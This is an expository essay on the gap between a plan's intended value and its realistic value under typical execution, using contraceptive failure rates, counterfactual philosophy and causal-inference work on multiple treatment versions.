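# Evaluating a plan as intended or by how people will probably carry it out

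## Two answers to what happens if people adopt a plan

There are two answers to what would happen if people adopted a plan, such as a course of treatment, a safety rule or a piece of advice. One is the outcome if people do everything in the plan as its author intended. The other is the outcome to expect from the people who will actually carry it out, some of whom will forget steps or cut corners, and a few of whom will improve on the plan. The two answers can differ greatly, and the plan that is better by one answer can be worse by the other.

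Official tables on contraception, for example, have shown both answers side by side. For each method, they list the percentage of women who have an unintended pregnancy within the first year of using it. The perfect-use column covers couples who follow the directions every time. The typical-use column covers everyone who uses the method, including people who miss pills or use condoms only some of the time.

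The contraceptive pill has a failure rate of 0.3% under perfect use and 7% under typical use. For the copper IUD, a small T-shaped device that a doctor places inside the uterus, the rates are 0.6% and 0.8%. *Three-Year Contraceptive Failure Rates During the HER Salt Lake Contraceptive Initiative* (Sanders, Carter and colleagues, 2026) gives all four figures. The current public page of the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), *Contraception and Birth Control Methods*, gives the same typical-use rates, taken from the 2023 edition of the handbook *Contraceptive Technology*, but no perfect-use rates. An older CDC table for clinicians, *Appendix D*, gives the same four figures except that its typical-use rate for the pill is 9%.

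The pill fails less often than the IUD with perfect use, but almost nine times as often with typical use. The Guttmacher Institute, a US research organisation, explains in a 2020 fact sheet that IUDs have low typical-use failure rates because they need no intervention from the user. A woman on the pill has to remember to take it every day.

The evidence for the IUD's advantage under typical use is stronger, though, than the evidence for the pill's advantage under perfect use. The IUD's advantage is large, while the pill's is only three pregnancies per thousand women and depends on some judgement calls, which Trussell (2011) describes in *Contraceptive failure in the United States*. The lowest pregnancy rate that any study had reported for the combined pill was zero, but newer studies had found that women who take it perfectly do, rarely, become pregnant. Trussell therefore set the rate "at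 the very low level of 0.3%". For the copper IUD, Trussell started from the typical-use figure and removed pregnancies that happened when the device was not known to be in place, on the "perhaps-questionable assumption" that these were the user's failures. A 2018 version of the table, reprinted in UpToDate's *Contraception* (2020), has a footnote to the intrauterine methods that cautions against emphasizing differences between rates below 1%. The safest reading is that the two methods are about equally effective under perfect use, with the pill perhaps slightly better, and that the IUD is much more effective under typical use.

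### Intended value and realistic value

A *plan* describes what people are to do, usually leaving some details open. An *execution* is one complete way people could carry out a plan they have adopted. For the pill, an execution would be a whole year's record of which tablets a woman took and when. A *faithful execution* does everything the plan asks, as its author meant it. The *execution distribution* assigns a probability to each execution, given who adopts the plan and in what circumstances.

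Write $e$ for an execution, $e^*$ for the faithful one, and $V(e)$ for the value of the outcome that $e$ brings. The *intended value* of the plan is the value of the outcome if people execute it faithfully:

$$\text{intended value} = V(e^*)$$

The *realistic value* is the expected value over all the likely executions. Take the value of each one, multiply it by the probability that people who have adopted the plan will carry it out that way, and add up the results:

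$$\text{realistic value} = \sum_{e} P(e \mid \text{plan adopted}) \, V(e)$$

Even when people carry out a plan exactly as intended, the outcome depends partly on luck. For example, three in a thousand perfect users of the pill still become pregnant. $V(e)$ averages over this luck, so intended value is the average result of faithful execution, not the best possible result.

*Execution loss* is intended value minus realistic value. If value means the number of women in a hundred who get through the first year without an unintended pregnancy, the published rates give:

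| Method | Intended value | Realistic value | Execution loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pill | 99.7 | 93.0 | 6.7 |
| Copper IUD | 99.4 | 99.2 | 0.2 |

A *ranking reversal* occurs when one plan has the higher intended value and another has the higher realistic value. The pill and the copper IUD are an example (with the caution about the pill's tiny lead), since the pill's extra execution loss of 6.5 is much larger than its 0.3 advantage in intended value. The scale counts only pregnancies. People choosing a contraceptive also weigh side effects, cost and ease of use, as the Guttmacher Institute notes in its summary of a 2025 review, so neither column is enough to decide what a particular woman should do.

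Execution loss has two ingredients, and Trussell separates them: how hard it is to use a method perfectly, and how unforgiving the method is when people don't. The formula for realistic value makes this exact in the simplest case. Suppose there are only two executions, perfect and imperfect, and a share $q$ of users are imperfect. Then

$$\text{execution loss} = q \times \left[ V(\text{perfect}) - V(\text{imperfect}) \right]$$

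Here $q$ measures the difficulty and the bracket measures the unforgivingness. The pill's loss of 6.7 could arise because half of all users slip and about 14% of those become pregnant, or because a tenth slip and about 67% of those become pregnant. The two published columns are not enough to distinguish these cases, which need different remedies. The first calls for reminders and simpler packaging, and the second for a close look at what that tenth are doing. Trussell also wanted couples to have the pregnancy rate under imperfect use and the share of users who manage perfect use, but in 2011 nobody had these numbers for most methods.

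Execution loss can also be negative, when the people carrying out a plan know something the planner did not and improve on the plan by departing from it. Sanders and colleagues report a possible but weak example. Condom users in their study had a first-year failure rate of 1.9%, slightly below the published perfect-use rate of 2%, but this reflects one pregnancy among 52 people, with a confidence interval from 0.1% to 11.6%, which is too little evidence to rely on.

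### The same plan in different hands

The pill's published 7% failure rate reflects an execution distribution that depends on the users and their circumstances as well as on the pill. The HER Salt Lake initiative shows how much a change in circumstances might alter that distribution. It gave participants counselling that started from their own preferences, the method of their choice on the same day, an initial three months' supply of pills, and free refills after that. Sanders and colleagues followed 4,275 participants for up to three years. In the first year, the failure rate among pill users was 1.9%, compared with the published 7%. The tablets and directions were the same, but the pill's execution loss, measured from the published perfect-use rate, fell from 6.7 to 1.6 percentage points.

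It is harder to say how much of that fall came from the support, because the researchers did not randomise anyone and participants who know they are being watched may take their pills more carefully. The participants were recruited at Planned Parenthood clinics in Utah, and Sanders and colleagues suggest that the figures may represent "supported typical use". The earlier Contraceptive CHOICE Project also removed the cost barrier, but its users of pills, patches and rings still had 4.55 pregnancies per 100 participant-years. Its counselling favoured IUDs and implants, and Sanders and colleagues suspect that its pill users got less help and fewer packs.

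The failure rates of IUDs and implants were higher in Salt Lake City than in the published tables (1.5% for the copper IUD, against 0.8%), probably because the researchers searched birth certificates and medical records for pregnancies that other studies would have missed. The same search covered pill users, so if anything it should have raised their failure rate too. Their rate was still lower than in the tables, which strengthens the case for a real effect.

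The rates are 1.9% for the pill and 1.5% for the copper IUD, and their confidence intervals overlap almost entirely, so the IUD's large lead under typical use has mostly disappeared. A claim that one plan has a higher realistic value than another is incomplete without the people and setting it applies to.

### Recommending, adopting and completing

Recommending a plan, adopting it and completing it are different events, though they are easy to confuse. Intended value and realistic value are both values of a plan *given* that people have adopted it. They differ only in the assumption about how people then carry it out.

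Suppose a clinic recommends the pill to a hundred women and sixty of them start it. (The sixty is invented.) The 7% failure rate applies to those sixty. The other forty do something else, with its own results, and anyone who wants to know what the *recommendation* achieves has to count them too. Health economists have a formula for this. *Calculating Expected Value of Sample Information Adjusting for Imperfect Implementation* (2021) defines the value of current practice as

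$$C = \sum_{d=1}^{D} m_d \, \mathrm{E}_{\theta}\left[\mathrm{NB}_d(\theta)\right]$$

where $m_d$ is the market share of treatment $d$ and $\mathrm{NB}_d(\theta)$ is its net benefit, which depends on the unknown quantities $\theta$. In other words, each treatment's expected benefit counts in proportion to how many people get it. The formula also lets the market shares change once new evidence comes out, so that a study can be worth its cost partly because it shifts what people take up. "Implementation" in that title means uptake. It is a weighting over *which* plan people adopt, whereas the execution distribution is a weighting over *how* they carry out the one they have adopted. A full forecast of what a recommendation will do needs both. If an assessor mixes them into a single number, a superb plan that nobody wants looks just like a popular plan that falls apart in use.

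The way somebody recommends a plan can also affect whether people adopt it. In the CHOICE project, where counselling favoured long-acting methods, 77% of participants chose an IUD or an implant. About 56% chose one in a Salt Lake City project where counselling did not favour those methods. The projects drew on different populations, which may explain some of the difference.

Whether people complete a plan is part of how they carry it out, but the typical-use column stops counting people once they give up the method. It covers couples who start a method and counts their pregnancies during the first year "if they do not stop use for any other reason". Trussell puts the share still using their method after a year at 67% for the pill and 78% for the copper IUD, so of the sixty women who started the pill on the clinic's advice, about forty would still be on it twelve months later. The realistic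 value of the plan "use the pill for a year" has to include whatever happens to the women who stop. Some of them will switch to a better method and some to none, so counting them could raise or lower the plan's value.

A person can also complete a plan without following it faithfully. A woman can reach the end of a year on the pill having missed dozens of tablets. The data don't clearly separate women who are using a method from women who have abandoned it, because the national survey behind the typical-use rates counts a woman as using a method if she considers herself to be using it. Trussell points out that this can include a woman whose pills ran out several months ago.

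### Misjudging the plan and misjudging its users

A forecast that relies on intended value can be wrong because the assessor misjudges what faithful execution would bring, which is a mistake about $V(e^*)$. It can also be wrong because the assessor gets $V(e^*)$ right but assumes faithful execution when it will not happen, which is a mistake about $P(e \mid \text{plan adopted})$.

The contraceptive literature contains many mistakes about $V(e^*)$. Trussell judged that virtually all the published rates of method failure were too low because researchers had calculated them wrongly. For natural family planning, researchers divided the pregnancies that occurred under perfect use by *all* the months of use, perfect or not, which made perfect use look safer than it is. Published failure rates for vasectomy were too low because surgeons are reluctant to write articles about their own failures. The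 diaphragm may be another example. Its perfect-use failure rate was 6% in the 2011 table and 16% in the 2018 version that UpToDate reprints. Unless the device or its users changed, at least one of those figures is far from the true rate for couples who follow the directions.

People who compute recommendations often assume that others will follow them exactly. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, consider algorithms that advise a human who then makes the decision, and observe that most of them solve for the best policy as if the human will always follow it. *Policy learning*, the use of data to work out who should get which treatment, is open to the same mistake. *Policy Learning with Observational Data* (2026), a study of hepatitis C treatment for patients who also have HIV, warns that a rule may allocate treatments badly if it relies on estimates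 of their effects under perfect adherence. Its remedy is to replace the fixed level of adherence with a prediction for each patient under each treatment. Assuming the same reduction in adherence for every treatment would miss the fact that a patient may keep to one regimen and drop another, just as a woman may forget to take pills but would not need to remember a daily dose with an IUD.

*Producing Policy Recommendations* (2026) takes the stricter view that a study of one version of a policy informs only a policymaker who intends to intervene in exactly the same way. Its example is an information campaign, which a government could run by flyer, WhatsApp message or YouTube video. A plan that says only "inform every household" could be carried out faithfully in any of these ways. This is a good reason not to apply the results of a WhatsApp campaign to a flyer campaign. But the view is too strict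 for a policymaker who has evidence on several versions and a fair idea of which ones local offices will use, because that is enough to estimate a realistic value for the plan.

Telling the two mistakes apart requires the right evidence. A trial whose staff enforce every step can show that a plan achieves less than people hoped even when followed faithfully, but it cannot show that ordinary users will skip half the steps. A disappointing result in the field may mean that the plan is poor or that people did not follow it, and finding out which requires a record of what they did.

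The mistakes can also offset each other. Someone who wrongly believed that the pill fails 5% of perfect users, and wrongly assumed that everyone takes it perfectly, would forecast a 5% failure rate. That is much closer to the observed 7% than the 0.3% forecast by someone who knew the correct rate for perfect users and made only the second mistake.

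## Deciding what counts as carrying out the plan

The formula for intended value simplifies matters by including only one faithful execution, $e^*$. People can follow most plans faithfully in several ways, with different results, so an evaluator has to decide which executions count as carrying out a plan before valuing it.

### Unstated details, delegated choices and departures

Suppose a doctor gives a patient with high blood pressure this plan: "Take one tablet a day for three months. Exercise for 30 minutes a day, in whatever way you like." The plan has *unstated details*, which its text does not cover, such as whether the patient takes the tablet in the morning or the evening. It also has a *delegated choice*, the form of exercise, which the doctor knowingly left to the patient. The patient may also make *departures*, which conflict with the text, such as skipping tablets or stopping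 exercise after ten minutes.

Only departures make an execution unfaithful. If the patient might take the tablet in the morning or the evening, and might walk or swim, the plan has at least four faithful executions. Here are some invented figures for the fall in systolic blood pressure (the upper number in a reading) that each one brings, in millimetres of mercury:

| | Walking | Swimming |
|---|---|---|
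| Morning tablet | 8 | 10 |
| Evening tablet | 11 | 13 |

The plan's intended value therefore ranges from 8 to 13. If its realistic value is 7, the execution loss could be from 1 to 6. A rival plan with an intended value of 10 could rank above or below this plan on intended value.

Someone carries out a plan faithfully if they do what it requires, whatever the result. A patient who takes the tablet in the evening and swims for 25 minutes a day has departed from the plan, even if their blood pressure falls by 12.

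To get from the range to a single number, the evaluator needs a rule for choosing among the faithful executions. The evaluator could follow the author's intention. If the doctor had evening doses in mind, because patients in the drug's trials took it in the evening, the range narrows to between 11 and 13. Another rule could be to take the best reading of the plan, which gives 13. A third could be to take the most natural reading, meaning the one an ordinary reader would reach. Most patients might assume that a daily tablet is taken with breakfast and that exercise means walking, which gives 8.

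The best reading is a poor rule because it rewards vagueness. The plan "do whatever lowers your blood pressure most" would score at least as high as any other, though it contains no advice. The author's intention is a better default, and the definition of faithful execution already relies on it. Sometimes nobody can recover that intention, or a committee wrote the plan and its members had different things in mind, and then the natural reading is a sensible fallback. It also helps to know when the author's intention and the natural reading differ, as they do here. A patient who takes the tablet at breakfast has followed the doctor's words but misunderstood the intention, and the remedy is to add "in the evening" to the plan rather than keep reminding the patient to follow it.

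The doctor's intention cannot settle the delegated choice, because the doctor intended to leave the exercise open. The evaluator can report the remaining range or average over the choices patients are likely to make. The average is often more useful, especially if the doctor delegated the choice because patients know best which exercise they will keep up. But it requires information about how people behave. An evaluator who uses it should therefore say that it brings part of the execution distribution into what is supposed to be the intended value.

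### How much detail is enough

Epidemiologists have long argued about the same problem in causal questions. Miguel Hernán's "Does water kill?" (2016) uses the example of the London cholera epidemic of 1854, in which John Snow deduced that people were dying from the water. Hernán argues that the effect of drinking water on death is unclear until somebody supplies the details. Lundberg (2019), in *Versions of Treatment*, retraces how the question becomes more precise. "Water" becomes fresh water, then a swig of fresh water, then a swig from the Broad Street pump between 31 August and 10 September. The question also needs a comparison, which is drinking only from other pumps, and a statement of what the drinker does next, which is not to start rehydration treatment if diarrhoea begins. Hernán advises adding detail "until no meaningful vagueness remains".

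Hernán has the same complaint about asking how obesity affects mortality. Some researchers do not consider this a good scientific question, according to the *Miguel Hernan* page of the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health. Two people can reach the same weight in different ways, one by smoking and the other by moderate exercise, and their risks of death will differ.

One objection is that nobody can specify an intervention completely. Lundberg points out that even experiments in social science involve some unavoidable vagueness. For example, a researcher who sends people a push notification telling them to take a walk will reach some on an iPhone, some on an Android phone, and some not at all. *The C-word, the P-word, and realism in epidemiology* contains the harsher criticism that the proposed restrictions on causal language fail their own standards of meaningfulness. The computer scientist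 Judea Pearl replied to the obesity argument in *Does Obesity Shorten Life?* He accepted that body mass index is a coarse stand-in for obesity but denied that difficulty in measuring obesity makes its effect ill defined.

The point about completeness is correct, but it doesn't weaken Hernán's position much, because he asks only for the removal of *meaningful* vagueness. He needs a way to tell which vagueness is meaningful. Tyler VanderWeele, another Harvard epidemiologist, offers one in the appendix to *On Well-defined Hypothetical Interventions in the Potential Outcomes Framework* (2018). He defines a supposition as well defined for a given outcome if, together with the rest of the state of the world and the laws of nature, it fixes one outcome for each person, or one probability distribution over outcomes. For example, "the patient takes pill A" is ambiguous if the outcome depends on whether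 the patient takes it in the morning or the evening, but precise enough if the time makes no difference.

Under this definition, ambiguity depends on which outcome is considered, and VanderWeele notes that a coarser outcome can reduce it. Suppose the figures in the table hold for a patient whose systolic pressure starts at 137, and the doctor cares only about getting it below 130. All four faithful executions bring the pressure to between 124 and 129, so they all succeed and the plan needs no further detail for this outcome. For a patient who starts at 140, the final pressure is between 127 and 132, so the time of day matters again.

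This test is somewhat circular, because the evaluator has to know whether the time of day affects the outcome before knowing whether to ask about it. Hernán accepts this, and the Harvard page says that researchers need subject-matter knowledge to ask causal questions as well as to answer them. In practice, a pharmacologist can often say which details are likely to matter. An evaluator comparing two plans can stop adding details once the remaining ones could not change which plan is better.

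Adding details to the plan itself has a drawback that adding them to a research question does not. Once the doctor writes "in the evening", taking the tablet in the morning departs from the plan. The range of intended values narrows and its lower end rises, but the patient's blood pressure doesn't improve unless the new words change what the patient does. An author can raise a plan's intended value this way without changing its realistic value, and execution loss then grows by the same amount.

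### What "would" means when the supposition is vague

An evaluator can ask what *would* happen if the patient adopted the plan without specifying how faithfully the patient would follow it. Philosophers call claims of the form "if A happened, B would happen" counterfactuals, and the two classic accounts come from Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. Both use possible worlds, which are complete ways things could have gone. Roughly, a counterfactual is true when, among the worlds where A happens, B happens in those most similar to the actual world. Stalnaker holds that there is always exactly one most similar world, while Lewis allows several to tie, in which case B has to happen in all of them.

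William Starr illustrates the disagreement in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Counterfactuals* (2019) with a speaker aged 32 who wonders, "If I were older, would I be 35?" On Lewis's account, it is false that the speaker would be 35 and also false that the speaker would not be, because the speaker is 35 in some of the tied worlds and another age in others. The speaker only *might* be 35. Stalnaker cannot deny both claims, since in a single world the speaker is either 35 or some other age. He replies that it can be vague which world is the most similar, just as it can be vague whether a colour patch is red. Each way of settling the vagueness gives an answer, but nothing makes one way the right one.

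Suppose that the four faithful executions tie. Neither Lewis's account nor Stalnaker's then gives an average of the four falls in blood pressure. On Lewis's account, the claim that the patient's blood pressure would fall by at least 10 is false, because in one of the tied worlds it falls by only 8. The claim that it would fall by less than 10 is also false. An evaluator can truthfully say only that the fall would be between 8 and 13. On Stalnaker's account, exactly one of the four figures is correct, but it is indeterminate which one.

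Alan Hájek raises a related difficulty in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*. He argues that talk of "the consequences" of an action makes no sense on one understanding, and on another presupposes something startling about counterfactuals. The phrase "the consequences of adopting the plan" has the same problem.

The assumption that only faithful executions tie was also generous. If the patient is actually forgetful, then in the most similar worlds where the patient adopts the plan, the patient is presumably still forgetful and misses tablets. To get the faithful outcome, the evaluator has to suppose something stronger, that the patient adopts the plan *and follows it*. The faithfulness then comes from that supposition and not from the theory of "would".

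Similarity also doesn't reliably identify how people are most likely to carry out a plan. Lewis asks how long a one-inch line would be if it were longer than an inch. For any longer length one imagines, a line closer to an inch would be more similar to the actual one, so Lewis denies that there has to be a most similar world. Stalnaker replies that tiny differences don't count in most contexts, and that the cut-off might be a millimetre. Either way, judging by similarity favours the smallest change. If the plan is for people to "exercise more", the most similar worlds are those in which they exercise a minute or so more, which is probably not what the author meant and need not be what most people would do.

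Once people have actually adopted the plan, however, the most similar world in which they adopt it is, on both accounts, the actual world. What "would" happen if they adopted the plan is therefore what did happen, including the missed tablets. An evaluator who looks back at a failed programme and wants to know its intended value must again ask what would have happened if people had adopted *and followed* the plan.

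Stalnaker and Lewis don't deserve much of the blame for this. As the main entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, philosophers developed similarity analyses mainly to study the logic of counterfactuals, and attempts to use them to determine when particular counterfactuals are true have drawn intense criticism. Their accounts help an evaluator see that "would" can leave several outcomes open, but are much less useful for choosing among them.

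### Suppositions that can come true in several ways

Someone who assigns probabilities to the different ways a supposition could come true can average over them. Pearl, in *Physical and Metaphysical Counterfactuals* (2017), describes diners who had a terrible meal at restaurant 1 and wish they had asked their taxi driver for either of the other two restaurants in town. Of the town's drivers, 10% take every passenger to restaurant 3. The other 90% go to restaurant 1 eight times in nine and to restaurant 2 one time in nine. Overall, 80% of passengers end up at restaurant 1 and 10% at each of the others.

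If the diners had told the driver to avoid restaurant 1, the odds are nine to one that they would have gone to restaurant 2 rather than restaurant 3, assuming each driver sticks to their own preferences. The 90% of drivers who never go to restaurant 3 would all choose restaurant 2. Someone who knew only the overall percentages might say the two restaurants were equally likely, since they are equally popular.

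Suppose the food is good 80% of the time at restaurant 2 and 40% of the time at restaurant 3. The equal split gives a 60% chance of a good meal, and the nine-to-one split gives 76%. An evaluator who won't guess how drivers react to the instruction can only say that the chance is between 40% and 80%.

Pearl presents this as a debate about *imaging*, a procedure that moves the probability of each world where the supposition is false to the most similar worlds where it is true. Defenders of imaging say that an agent who believes the story about the drivers should accept the nine-to-one answer, and that an agent with no such information can do no better than the equal split. Their opponents say that the overall percentages don't determine what drivers do when their options shrink, so the answer should be the interval. Pearl shows that each imaging rule amounts to assuming that people choose among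 their options with particular probabilities. *Causal Modeling Semantics for Counterfactuals with Disjunctive Antecedents* (Rosella and Sprenger, 2023) also uses a weighted average, taken over the different ways of making "A or B" true.

The plan "avoid restaurant 1" leaves the choice of another restaurant to whoever carries it out. The opponents of imaging are right that the plan's wording doesn't determine how much weight each alternative should get. An evaluator has to base the weights on evidence about the people who carry out the plan, and can then average over the alternatives using the methods epidemiologists have for averaging over versions of a treatment. Without such evidence, the evaluator should give the interval of values that the alternatives span.

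### When there is no answer to give

Sometimes an evaluator should decline to give a figure. *Third-person counterfactuals*, a 2015 post by Benya Fallenstein, gives a precise account of when to do so in agent foundations, the mathematical study of idealised decision-makers. Someone deciding whether to do X uses a first-person counterfactual when they consider what would happen if they did it. Someone considering whether *another* agent should have done X uses a third-person counterfactual, as does anyone who evaluates how other people carried out a plan.

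Fallenstein's agents are mathematical objects, so that it is possible to prove things about what they do. Let $A_i$ mean that the agent takes action $i$, and $U_j$ that the $j$-th best outcome occurs. GL is a logic that describes what ordinary arithmetic can prove, and $\vdash$ means "proves". Then action $i$ leads to outcome $j$ if both of these hold:

$$\mathrm{GL} \vdash A_i \rightarrow U_j \qquad \text{and} \qquad \mathrm{GL} \nvdash \neg A_i$$

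In words, there is a proof that the outcome occurs if the agent takes the action, and there is *no* proof that the agent doesn't take the action. The second condition is needed because in logic a false statement implies everything. If there is a proof that an agent never takes action 1, there are also proofs that action 1 leads to the best outcome and that it leads to the worst.

When the second condition fails, Fallenstein says that there are "not enough counterfactuals", because no consistent scenario exists in which the agent takes the action. For example, if an agent is built to always take its third option, there is no good answer to what it would have achieved with its first. When the second condition holds but the first fails for every outcome, the counterfactuals are "ambiguous", because the action leads to different outcomes in different consistent scenarios.

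Both failures have rough counterparts in human plans. A plan may require something that the people carrying it out cannot do, such as taking daily readings from a monitor that the patient doesn't own. Chakraborty, Pym and Caulfield (2026) propose that an agent "could have done otherwise" only if some course of action was open to it, given what it could observe and the resources it had. By that standard, this patient cannot carry out the plan faithfully, and the evaluator should say so instead of using the figure for a patient with a monitor. The taxi ride is the counterpart of ambiguity, because the supposition doesn't specify something that affects the result.

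The analogy has limits. Fallenstein's test requires proof, so a single consistent scenario with a different outcome is enough to block an answer. Nearly every human plan would be ambiguous by that standard, but an evaluator of human plans can give unlikely executions a low weight. The test also involves supposing that a fixed program does something other than what it does, which is logically impossible, whereas a forgetful patient remembering every tablet for three months is only improbable. Soares and Fallenstein call a logically impossible supposition a counterpossible in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, and *Two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* criticizes the whole idea.

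Fallenstein also warned that the test can return a definite answer that seems wrong, and gave an example in a follow-up. In it, action 1 leads to the best outcome unless there is a proof that the agent doesn't take action 1, in which case action 1 leads to the worst. Intuitively, the agent should take action 1. But the kind of agent Fallenstein considers takes action 1 only in peculiar scenarios where such a "proof" exists, so the test associates action 1 with the worst outcome.

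This problem does carry over to people. In an example from *Which counterfactuals should an AI follow?*, a judge gives an instruction to act as if a man had not been involved in a bank brawl, although the judge and a journalist have both behaved as if he was. If he wasn't involved, the best explanation of their behaviour might be a conspiracy to frame him, which the judge didn't mean anyone to suppose. Similarly, if an evaluator supposes that a careless hospital ward follows a checklist perfectly, the most likely explanation may be that inspectors are present, which would change other things too. The evaluator should suppose that the ward uses the checklist carefully, without also supposing that inspectors are there.

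Fallenstein also distinguishes between asking whether *another* agent would have done better and asking whether the *same* agent would have done better by acting differently. The first question is easier to analyse, but people seem to care about the second. Evaluators of plans are similarly tempted to measure what a plan achieves when an expert team carries it out, which is easier than finding out what it would achieve if a particular ward followed it. The results can differ even if both teams follow the plan equally faithfully, because they have different patients and equipment.

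### Supposing that people adopt a plan and learning that they did

"If people adopt this plan" is also ambiguous in another way. It can mean *supposing* that somebody causes them to adopt it, or *learning* that they have adopted it. Learning this also gives evidence about what kind of people they are. Pearl gives the example of patients who avoid going to the doctor to reduce the probability that they are seriously ill. People who have gone to the doctor are more likely to be ill, but going does not make them ill.

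Pearl's notation for supposing an intervention is $do(x)$. To work out its effect, one removes whatever normally determines $x$ from the causal model, sets $x$ to the chosen value, and leaves the rest of the model alone. Suppose that half of all patients are organised and half are disorganised, and that 80% of the organised ones would choose the blood-pressure plan of their own accord, against 20% of the disorganised ones. Of those who adopt it, 90% of the organised patients follow it faithfully and 40% of the disorganised ones do. (All of these numbers are invented.) If $z$ stands for the type of patient, then

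$$P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{adopt}) = \sum_z P(z \mid \text{adopt})\, P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{adopt}, z) = 0.8 \times 0.9 + 0.2 \times 0.4 = 0.80$$

$$P(\text{faithful} \mid do(\text{adopt})) = \sum_z P(z)\, P(\text{faithful} \mid \text{adopt}, z) = 0.5 \times 0.9 + 0.5 \times 0.4 = 0.65$$

A clinic that observed its volunteers and then put every patient on the plan would expect 80% to follow it but would get 65%. Even 65% is right only if organised patients who had no choice follow the plan as often as those who chose it, and resentment could make the figure lower.

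The definition of realistic value weights each execution by $P(e \mid \text{plan adopted})$, and the right way to read that expression depends on the question. For someone predicting results among patients who have already chosen the plan, it means what one learns from their choice. For a health service about to put everyone on the plan, it means $do(\text{adopt})$. A doctor who merely recommends the plan is in between, because the recommendation is an intervention but the patients still select themselves, and the people to ask about are those who would take up the plan on the doctor's advice. (A patient choosing a plan for themselves faces a different puzzle, about how to treat their own later choices.)

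The pill's 7% typical-use failure rate has the same limitation, because many of the women in the data presumably chose the pill thinking they could remember to take it every day. If a health service stopped offering IUDs and switched their users to the pill, those women could well have a higher failure rate.

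## Estimating how the plan will actually be carried out

To estimate a plan's realistic value, an evaluator needs an execution distribution, meaning the probability of each way people might carry out the plan. The plan's text doesn't provide these probabilities. Epidemiologists face the same problem whenever a treatment has several versions. They have worked out what a researcher must know to average the treatment's effect over those versions, and why an average that is right in one place can be wrong in another.

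### Averaging over versions of a treatment

Researchers who study cause and effect usually write $Y(a)$ for the outcome a person would have under treatment $a$. The notation assumes that it makes no difference how the person gets the treatment. VanderWeele and Hernán (2011), in *Causal inference under multiple versions of treatment*, drop that assumption and write $Y(a, k)$ for the outcome under treatment $a$ delivered by means $k$. If $a$ is surgery, $k$ could be the surgeon who operates. They then write $K(a)$ for the version a particular person would in fact get under treatment $a$. (Their own notation has an extra superscript.) The overall effect of treatment $a$ compared with treatment $a^*$ is

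$$\mathrm{E}\left[Y(a, K(a))\right] - \mathrm{E}\left[Y(a^*, K(a^*))\right]$$

The first term is the realistic value of giving everyone treatment $a$, which is the average outcome if each person gets the version they would get in practice.

Their main example is a choice between surgery and radiation for cancer patients. Surgeons differ in skill, but a policymaker can't send every patient to the best one, because no surgeon could perform that many operations. Suppose a region has three surgeons and a hundred patients a year, with these invented figures:

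| | Patients treated | Five-year survival |
|---|---|---|
| Surgeon 1 | 20 | 95% |
| Surgeon 2 | 50 | 88% |
| Surgeon 3 | 30 | 80% |

The average survival rate with surgery is $0.20 \times 95 + 0.50 \times 88 + 0.30 \times 80 = 87\%$. If 90% of patients survive with radiation, surgery looks better to someone thinking of the best surgeon, but a health service that moved everyone from radiation to surgery would lose three more patients in every hundred.

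Radiation has versions too, so its 90% must also be an average. VanderWeele and Hernán point out that any claim that one treatment is better on average is relative to how versions are currently assigned. A rarely used version of the treatment with the worse average could be better than every version of the other. If one small radiation clinic had a survival rate of 97%, the region might do better to expand that clinic than to debate whether to use surgery.

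We can estimate the average of 87% in two ways, which need different data. One is to calculate it from the table, using each surgeon's results and the share of patients each would treat. The results have to come from comparable patients, because if the best surgeon gets the sickest patients, that surgeon's raw record will look worse than it should.

The other way is to ignore the surgeons and look at how patients fare after surgery. This works even if nobody recorded who operated, but the researcher has to adjust for more than the usual differences between patients. Anything that influences both whether a patient has surgery and which surgeon operates can distort the estimate, even if it has no other influence on health.

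VanderWeele and Hernán show this with two health plans that each cover half of a population. They don't name the outcome, so this report calls it recovery. Half of all patients recover without surgery, 70% recover after an operation by surgeon 1, and 90% after one by surgeon 2. The first plan pays for surgery for 20% of its members and sends 42% of those to surgeon 1. The second pays for 60% and sends 72% of those to surgeon 1. If the whole population had surgery, surgeon 1 would operate on 57% and 78.6% would recover, so the true effect of surgery is 28.6 percentage points. But three quarters of the people who actually have surgery belong to the second plan, so surgeon 1 performs 64.5% of the actual operations. A researcher who compares patients with and without surgery, and ignores their plans, gets 27.1 points. The error is small only because the surgeons and the plans are not very different.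 Randomising who has surgery would remove the error.

Both methods describe people who already use the treatment, but a new plan is often meant for people who don't. Taubman and colleagues, whose work VanderWeele and Hernán formalise, asked how much heart disease there would be if everyone exercised for at least 30 minutes a day. They assumed no change for people who already exercised that much and tried two assumptions about the rest. The first was that they would all exercise for exactly 30 minutes. The second was that their minutes would vary in the same way as those of similar people who already did 30 or more.

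People who exercise by choice may do much more than people who exercise because of a plan, so the second assumption may be wrong even though it sounds more realistic. It gives the right answer only if the researcher has measured everything that influences both whether people exercise and for how long. Reluctant exercisers will probably stay close to the minimum, so the first assumption is the safer guess for them. Neither assumption accounts for people who adopt the plan but manage only ten minutes.

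### Carrying an estimate to another population

Suppose that two other regions have surgeons exactly as skilled as the three in the table, but that their patients are distributed among them differently:

| Share of patients treated by | Surgeon 1 | Surgeon 2 | Surgeon 3 | Average survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original region | 20% | 50% | 30% | 87% |
| Rural region | 5% | 25% | 70% | 83% |
| City | 60% | 30% | 10% | 91% |

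If radiation still saves 90%, surgery is the better policy in the city and the worse one in the other two regions. The original region's estimate of 87% was correct, but relying on it would lead the city to choose radiation. Hernán and VanderWeele (2011) explain in *Compound treatments and transportability of causal inference* that the effect of a treatment with many possible implementations depends on the distribution of versions in the population, so the effect elsewhere can be unpredictable when nobody knows what the versions were. A researcher therefore doesn't need a record of who operated to estimate the average in the original region, but does need one to advise the city.

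*Formulating causal questions and principled statistical answers* gives the example of starting to breastfeed. Mothers who start differ in whether they continue for three months and whether they add formula. If a campaign persuades more mothers to start, the mix of these practices may differ from the mix among mothers who started unprompted, and so may the average infant weight at three months.

Methods for applying results from one population to another mostly adjust for differences between the people, such as their age or the severity of their disease. *Transportability Analyses in Comparative Effectiveness Research* (Adamson, Liu and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework for this work that the International Society for Pharmacoepidemiology has endorsed. Its glossary still lists the absence of multiple versions of a treatment as part of a basic assumption. Adamson, Liu and colleagues also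 warn that differences in treatment patterns between settings can make it impossible to apply the results.

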